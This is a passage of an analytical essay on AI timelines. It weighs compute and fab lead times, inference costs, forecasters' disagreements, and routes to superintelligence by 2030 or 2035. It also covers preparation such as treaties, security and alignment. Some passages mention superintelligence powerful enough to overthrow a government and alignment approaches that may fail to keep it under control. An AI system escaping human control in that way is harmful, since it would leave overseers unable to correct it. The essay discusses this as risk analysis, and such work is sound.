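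80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data problem. *Slowdown After 2028* is much more pessimistic, because it suggests that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained from human text. If so, generated data is a poor substitute for human text, which runs out at about the time that compute growth slows. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. This autumn's proofs make the claim about reasoning training harder to believe for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but the worry still seems reasonable for work that can't be checked automatically.

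The supply of researchers is also finite, and AI companies need more of them as the easy ideas run out. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly unless AI can do the researchers' work by then. If growth in both compute and the workforce slows dramatically, it thinks progress that would have taken two years could take five to seven.

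### Longer waits for bigger projects

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for things to be built. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated lead times, meaning how long it takes to get from planning an AI project to putting it into use:

| What the project requires | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
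| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait for a project. Investors also won't risk a thousandfold increase all at once. They are more likely to fund one step and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next, so a longer wait for one project delays the decision about the one after it.

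OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay the trillion-dollar mark to around 2035.

The delays can add up to five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than 100 times $15 billion. A rough reconstruction treats growth as a series of investment rounds, each of which multiplies the compute by 2.2 and takes about four months longer than the one before.

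| Value of compute | Date with no extra delay | Date with lengthening rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1.7 trillion | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 |

The total passes a trillion dollars in late 2030 without the extra delay and in late 2034 with it, close to Epoch AI's dates. The 2034 date depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold increase adds a year of delay. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI estimates the delay at eight months and says it could plausibly be four. In this reconstruction, eight months gives 2033 and four gives 2032.

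Spending plans for 2026 show no slowdown. The 2.2-fold growth rate is based on OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 total. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year.

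A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity planned for 2027 must already be under construction. The longest waits come when companies need new fabs, which may not happen until the end of the decade, so these plans don't yet test the most important part of the forecast.

### What a slowdown does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, and the same chance in each later year if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it arrives within *n* years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% by the end of 2030 and 61% by the end of 2035.

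If progress slows after 2030, so that what used to take two years takes five, the yearly chance falls to about 4%. If it takes three years instead, the yearly chance falls to about 7%.

| Yearly chance after 2030 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 61% | Mid-2033 |
| 7% | 34% | 54% | Late 2034 |
| 4% | 34% | 47% | 2037 |

Two people can therefore agree completely about the next four years and still give medians four years apart. If 2030 passed without AGI, their medians would be much further apart. At the start of 2031, the forecaster who assumes a steady 10% annual chance would expect a median wait of six or seven more years. For the one who assumes 4%, the median wait would be 17 years, which would move their median date from 2037 to the end of 2047.

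The probabilities that 80,000 Hours gives don't clearly show such a drop. It gives a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects in the next few years, a 30% chance that this takes longer but happens before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If "the next few years" means by the end of 2029, the yearly chance falls from about 16% to 11%. If it means by the end of 2030, the yearly chance doesn't fall at all before 2036. (The organisation warns that its numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so they can't bear much analysis.)

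### What could make up for slower compute growth?

Better algorithms are the most obvious candidate for offsetting slower growth in compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which is equivalent to tripling the number of chips each year. Total compute also grows about threefold a year, so the combined growth is about ninefold. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, combined growth would fall to about 4.5-fold. Each further tenfold increase would then take about one and a half times as long, as in the 7% row.

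Algorithms may be improving much faster than that. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold yearly improvement, in which case slower compute growth would hardly matter. The estimate leaves out proprietary models whose training compute isn't known. Whatever the rate, a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

AI might also help people build chips and data centres faster. Data centres can already be built faster than usual, since xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days when one to two years is typical. AI could improve designs and robots could do some of the construction, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. This help would also come late, because if AI became good enough in 2029 to help chipmakers plan a new fab, and the fab still took four years, its chips would arrive in 2033.

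People who predict that AI progress will stall have a poor record. In 2024, many thought progress was ending because bigger models were bringing smaller gains, just as training models to reason was taking off. 80,000 Hours says researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, because they start looking when the old one weakens. *AI in 2030* cited proving a substantial new theorem as a task on which AI wasn't yet improving much, and a year later OpenAI published hundreds of results.

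This record is less reassuring about chips, because the earlier predictions were about training methods. A small team can sometimes invent a new method in months, but a fab takes longer to build. Still, a chip shortage wouldn't stop progress. Epoch AI points out that even if spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and companies could still train better models.

### Will models become too expensive to run?

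Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner and for a different reason. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning well. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for the reasoning every time someone uses the model.

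Ord based his estimate of the returns on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a maths competition for school students, letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. That gain is roughly half as large, so matching the gain from longer thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

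He expected little slowing in 2026 because developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. After those increases, he thought scaling would be "maybe half as big a deal" as before.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that harder tasks often need more computation per use but doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Allowing for the higher price per token, the cost had fallen threefold in eight months. If costs fall tenfold a year, a $50,000 task costs $500 two years later. In September, Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year.

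Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its horizontal axes and researchers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then. In one comparison, a newer training method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1's.

Because costs are falling, much of the expense that Ord treats as a permanent burden would only cause a delay. An ability that is 100 times too expensive when it first appears becomes affordable in about two years. This delay matters more for automated AI research, which needs thousands of copies running at once, than for the date of the first superintelligence, since a company would probably pay almost anything to run one.

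Shortages could also lengthen the delay. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. By May, renting AI chips cost about 30% more than at the start of this year, and Anthropic's customers were complaining about outages and stricter usage limits.

Ord had expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's capabilities index was still on the trend it had followed since late 2024. But Ord had warned that benchmarks could hide a slowdown, because they mostly ignore cost and favour tasks with checkable answers. A fairer test of his prediction for 2027 would be to compare how much a customer can get done for a fixed price in 2027 and in 2026.

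## What becomes possible in ten years that is not possible in five?

Even if AI improves more slowly in the early 2030s, those years allow time for projects that are hard to speed up. The end of 2030 is about four years from December 2026, and the end of 2035 is about nine. Automated AI research could bring superintelligence within either period, but most other routes include at least one step that took around five years the last time people did something similar.

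### A new way for machines to learn

If LLMs never learn well enough on the job, researchers will have to replace them. That would mean finding a better learning method, showing that it works in a small system and then scaling it up. The transformer took five years and nine months to go through those stages. Google researchers published the design in June 2017, OpenAI used it for GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

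If someone published a new method this month and its development took as long, it would reach the equivalent of GPT-4 in September 2032. To reach that stage by the end of 2030, its inventors would have had to publish by March 2025. To reach it by the end of 2035, they have until March 2030. (GPT-4 was a long way from superintelligence, so even these deadlines are lenient.)

The next method could take less time to develop, even without AI's help. Companies spent some of the six years building bigger clusters, gathering text and convincing investors, and a new method could use much of what they now have. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024 and announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem about two years later. But developers were adding reasoning to models that already worked, which is easier than starting again with a different design.

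AI's help might shorten the wait further. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic's overall progress, but doesn't speed up construction or long training runs. If s is the share of the old 69 months that went on research, then

new lag = 69 × (1 − s/2) months

If the lag was all research, it falls to about 35 months and the new method matures in autumn 2029. If half was research, it falls to 52 months and the method matures in spring 2031. To meet the 2030 deadline, somebody has to publish the method now, and research has to account for at least 60% of the time. AI's help may keep growing, which would bring these dates forward. However, METR measured well-specified tasks, and looking for a new idea is very poorly specified, so AI may speed it up less.

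A small group could also unexpectedly find a method that needs little compute. In a discussion thread, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant replied to this worry that sudden design breakthroughs using much less compute than the leading models have been rare. The same participant would worry more if much more effort were going into the search, and thousands of automated researchers would provide that effort.

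### Robots, chip factories and experiments

The research loop could also widen to include AI and robots building chip factories and power plants and running physical experiments. AI would first have to become good at engineering. Companies would then need large numbers of robots that can do skilled manual work, and after that new chip factories, which take four to five years each.

If AI were ready to start on all this in 2028, the first extra chips would arrive in 2032 or 2033. The loop couldn't finish by 2030. It could finish once by 2035, but twice only if robots build fabs much faster than people do. Some experiments take just as long. A drug trial that starts next month and follows patients for five years will finish in 2032, even if a very capable AI designed it.

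*AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which governments deliberately hold AI back, gives dates for this kind of growth. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, AI is about as good as the top human experts between 2030 and 2035, but no better. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85% of all work, and the economy grows by around 100% a year. Even forecasters who expect very fast progress therefore allow five years to get from expert-level AI to an economy that runs mostly on machines, though their scenario isn't meant to show the fastest possible build-out.

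Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could do it much faster. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), he told the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a fully automated economy might take about a year. He based this on American factories' switch from cars to planes in the Second World War, guessing that superintelligent AI could manage such a switch in a third or a fifth of the time. His one-year figure implies that the wartime switch took three to five years. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the wartime factories already had their workers, while most of the robots needed for full automation don't exist yet. His year also begins after superintelligence arrives, so the faster build-out can't help a physical loop reach superintelligence by 2030.

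### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for gradual automation

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, while arguing that this would take decades. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that he expected AI to do every remote job about five years earlier than Erdil, whose date was 2045.

Besiroglu thinks the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed too, and economic growth depended on the combination. He expects clever AI to be one of many such changes.

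The two also counted how often AI had gained a major new ability. Over about ten years it had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason about maths and code, or roughly one new ability every three years. Developers had increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the same period, or about three for each ability. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still lack coherence over very long tasks, independent action and a full grasp of images and sound. He thought compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

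This count gives very different dates depending on what drove the earlier steps. If time drove them, three more abilities at three years each takes us from 2025 to 2034. If compute drove them, the three abilities need nine more orders of magnitude of compute, and only enough is available for one ability. Erdil's date of 2045 makes more sense if compute matters a great deal.

Patel objected that reasoning had turned out to need only a small fraction of the compute that had gone into the models. Besiroglu replied that this looked like a small step only because so much groundwork was already in place. Anyone who tried to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and ways to make a large model run fast enough to practise. He expects agency to look simple in hindsight too, after years of similar work.

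Erdil uses "agency" to mean ordinary competence, such as making a plan, noticing that it isn't working and changing it. On an Epoch AI podcast in early 2025, he described Claude playing an old Pokémon game. Claude had been trained on many guides to the game and could probably have told a stuck player what to do, but it spent about three days lost in one cave.

Because nearly everyone has this kind of competence, he suspects it is hard for AI. If evolution has strongly selected for an ability, people should vary little in it, as they do in walking or picking things up. But getting computers from the level of an average club chess player to world champion took about 100,000 times more compute, so the gap between those two people must be enormous, and evolution can't have selected much for chess ability. By this argument, mathematics is relatively easy for AI and office work is hard. Erdil adds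 that jobs are more complex than they look, since a travel agent spends only a small part of the day booking flights.

Some of this is now out of date. In 2023 Erdil thought it might take ten years for AI companies to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at the top of that range. He had also expected models to take about twice as long as they did to reach gold-medal level in school mathematics contests. By early 2025 he had already cut ten years from his estimate of the time until remote work is fully automated because of these two misses. Patel said in a 2025 introduction that Erdil and Besiroglu didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil now puts the chance of a software-only one within three years at 10 to 20%.

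(He was too optimistic at least once. He thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, and the best models still couldn't do it reliably.)

In 2025 Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could download a new game from Steam and play it to the end without guides. Erdil now expects AI to do roughly that next year, yet his median for full automation is still 2040. He could defend both forecasts, because games don't involve factories or customers. But the earlier date for games suggests that the missing abilities were closer than the pair thought, and that more of the remaining delay he expects now comes from the economy around AI. His median still implies that full automation is more likely to come after 2035 than before it.

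### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread roughly as electricity and the internet did. In his Bankless debate with Kokotajlo, Narayanan described four steps. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn the improvement into products, people learn to use them, and finally businesses, laws and customs adapt. The last step is the slowest, and he expects the whole process to take decades.

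He gave software as an example. If AI could write large programs with little help, companies might stop selling one program to hundreds of customers and write a separate one for each team. Software engineers would spend most of the day finding out what a team needs. Somebody would have to invent that kind of company, and customers would have to learn to buy from it.

Kokotajlo replied that he also expected the economy of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. In *AI 2027*, most of the change happens inside the AI companies until superintelligence arrives, and the new factories come the year after. He expects delays after that too, but thinks competition between the United States and China would push both governments to cut regulations. Both men predicted the same thing for next year's economy, so it can't show which of them is right.

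Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagree more deeply about whether the concept of superintelligence makes sense. Narayanan thinks most work is more like writing than like chess, where more computation keeps helping. In writing, he thinks, people disagree about what is good, some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, and there is a limit to how persuasive a text can be. Kokotajlo said his definition requires AI to be only slightly better than the best person at everything. Narayanan then asked why being slightly better should change the world, since nobody expects the economy to grow tenfold when people improve a little.

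Kokotajlo answered by pointing to AI's speed. He had estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would make AI research 25 times faster. One of his methods starts with AI that thinks 30 times faster than people. It treats this as a company that runs 30 times faster but has a thirtieth of the compute for each unit of work, then subtracts what researchers said they would lose with so little compute. He admitted that he had done no such analysis for rocketry or plumbing. For those fields, he relied on the fact that the best people often take a quarter of the time an ordinary professional does, and argued that it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the fastest possible. This argument is reasonable for designing a rocket, but less so for how long a regulator or customer takes to trust it.

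Slow adoption delays AI's effects more than it delays the development of AI. It could also delay superintelligence if customers bought so little that investors stopped paying for bigger data centres, but so far revenue has grown faster than most people expected. A better argument for expecting slow adoption is that companies already have more AI than they know how to use. Semafor's *View* argues that today's models could drive years of growth even if nobody built a better one. Part of the delay may be sensible caution, since Naam found that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

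Even some people who expect human-level AI fairly soon are not certain that rapid economic growth would follow. On the Epoch AI podcast, Matthew Barnett gave a median estimate of 10 to 15 years for AI to gain the necessary abilities, but he was only 70 to 80% sure that cheap human-level AI would push economic growth above 30% a year.

### Slowing down on purpose

Governments could also delay superintelligence deliberately. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models while people keep using existing ones. Most other countries join by 2030. AI companies publish all their research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Researchers spend 2035 to 2039 working out how to train honest AI reliably and check that it is safe. Governments don't start to let AI surpass the best human experts until 2040.

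Agreements like this usually take years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on banning nuclear tests in 1958 and in 1963 signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests. At that speed, talks starting next month would produce a treaty in autumn 2031. Semafor compared *AI 2040* to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside.

The plan may also make a failure worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal stops software progress from about 2030 while the countries keep adding chips. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapses, whoever restarts the software loop would have up to 10,000 times as much compute. One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 35 to 40% risk that such a deal dissolves or stops working properly within five years. The extra compute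 could also help with safety research. The countries could limit it, but they would then give up much of the growth that makes the deal attractive.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI progress until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. The proposal, from a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets no end date for the halt, so under such a treaty superintelligence might arrive in 2035, in 2080, or never.

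Some AI companies now want a slower pace too. Amodei called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and AI company employees have published a letter about pacing. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists a news report that China rejected Amodei's call. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues went further and asked for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it's too early to pause.

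To set a pace, companies would have to agree on what to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. But the proposal covers only the first stage of training, so a company could hold its perplexity steady and still make rapid progress through reinforcement learning.

A milder slowdown also delays superintelligence less than it might seem. Suppose that at the end of 2027 the companies need one more year at full speed to build it. Halving their pace would delay it by one year, to the end of 2029. Delaying it until the end of 2030 would require slowing to a third of full speed, and until the end of 2035, to an eighth. A slowdown that starts late therefore has to be nearly a pause to delay superintelligence by several years.

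### Which routes fit which date

Some of these forecasters would reject the entries marked "contested". The slow-adoption row is about AI's effects, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the idea of superintelligence.

| Route | Slowest step | Before the end of 2030? | Before the end of 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs automate AI research | Acquiring research taste; chips for experiments | Yes (contested) | Yes (contested) |
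| New learning method | Finding it, then scaling it up for as long as six years | Only if someone finds it very soon and AI speeds up the rest (contested) | Yes, if someone finds it by about 2030 (contested) |
| Robots, fabs and experiments | Four to five years for each fab | No | One round of growth, which may not be enough (contested) |
| Gradual automation | Ordinary agency, and everything else the economy has to change | No | Possible, but less likely than not on Erdil's forecast (contested) |
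| Slow adoption | Changes to businesses, laws and customs | No transformation of the economy (contested) | Only the early stages (contested) |
| Deliberate slowdown | Agreement between the United States and China | Only if the slowdown is short or weak | Yes after a pause of a few years; no in *AI 2040* (contested) |

The last column lists more routes to superintelligence than the one before it, which is one reason to give the years from 2031 to 2035 a substantial share of the probability. The added routes don't make 2035 the best single guess, because most of them are slow and uncertain. If LLMs automate AI research by 2028, superintelligence may arrive before any of the other routes matter.

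### What people could do with the time

When superintelligence arrives also determines how much people can prepare. Some kinds of preparation have precedents, and the table is based on the assumption that each starts in January 2027 and takes as long as its precedent did.

| Preparation | Precedent | Time it took | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major AI law | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | Spring 2030 |
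| An arms-control treaty | Partial nuclear test ban | 4 years 9 months | Autumn 2031 |
| An influential book | Ord's estimate, from planning to effect | About 5 years | Early 2032 |
| A new research field | AI governance, from an unfamiliar idea to hundreds of practitioners | About 10 years | 2037 |

There is time to pass a law by the end of 2030, though many of the EU AI Act's duties began well after it entered into force. A treaty needs a little longer unless a crisis speeds up negotiations. By 2035 there is time for both, with several years left to find out what doesn't work.

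Better security is more urgent and may not take a decade, but a year could still be too short. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year unless companies slow down. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the system halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would find it very hard to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

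Alignment, which means getting an AI to do what people actually intend, is the least predictable item. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and Lifland and colleagues say that companies aren't on track to align even a SAR. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, and people may have to rely on that if superintelligence comes by 2030. A later date would let researchers study expert-level AI for years before anyone builds something better, which is the main purpose of *AI 2040*.

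### Plans for both dates

The usual reason to plan around the early date is that people would be least ready for it. Ord thinks governments and academics should put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should do the same, because he suspects some of them have gone beyond guarding against an early date and now stake their plans on it.

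Ord also warns that a later arrival would happen in a very different world. He wrote his essay in early 2026, and nine years before that, the transformer did not exist. Nine years after it, in 2035, other companies may lead the field, and China will have had 13 years to respond to American export controls by building its own chip industry. High unemployment could make voters much angrier about AI. People who warned of imminent danger may have lost their influence because nothing dramatic happened. A plan that depends on knowing the right person at today's leading company could be useless by then.

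Slow projects can be worth starting even under quite aggressive forecasts. Suppose a quick project helps whenever superintelligence arrives, while a slow one helps only if superintelligence arrives after 2028. If Erdil's 20% is the chance of an earlier arrival, the slow project has an 80% chance of helping, and it is the better choice if it does more than 1.25 times as much good as the quick one when it helps (1 ÷ 0.8). With Kokotajlo's odds, taken here as 55%, it has to do more than 2.2 times as much good (1 ÷ 0.45).

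Ord's experience suggests that some slow projects easily meet that threshold. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But that took 17 years, and a similar project started now would reach that size in 2043. The calculation also assumes that help is equally valuable whether superintelligence comes early or late. If help is worth three times as much in the early case, the quick project looks much better.

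Mowshowitz proposes that a good plan must work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. This is a sensible standard, but he says he hasn't seen a plan that would make things likely to go well if superintelligence comes in 2027. *AI 2040* as written fails in that case because its deal comes in 2029, although the AI Futures Project says it wants something like the plan soon and chose dates only because a story needs them.

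Few policies would be enough by themselves if superintelligence arrived in 2027, but some would help whether it arrives then or later. Better protection against theft is an obvious one, and a sensible plan is another. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in November that civilisation needs such a plan whether the chance is 20% or 50%, and that it doesn't have one. Patel concluded that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now.
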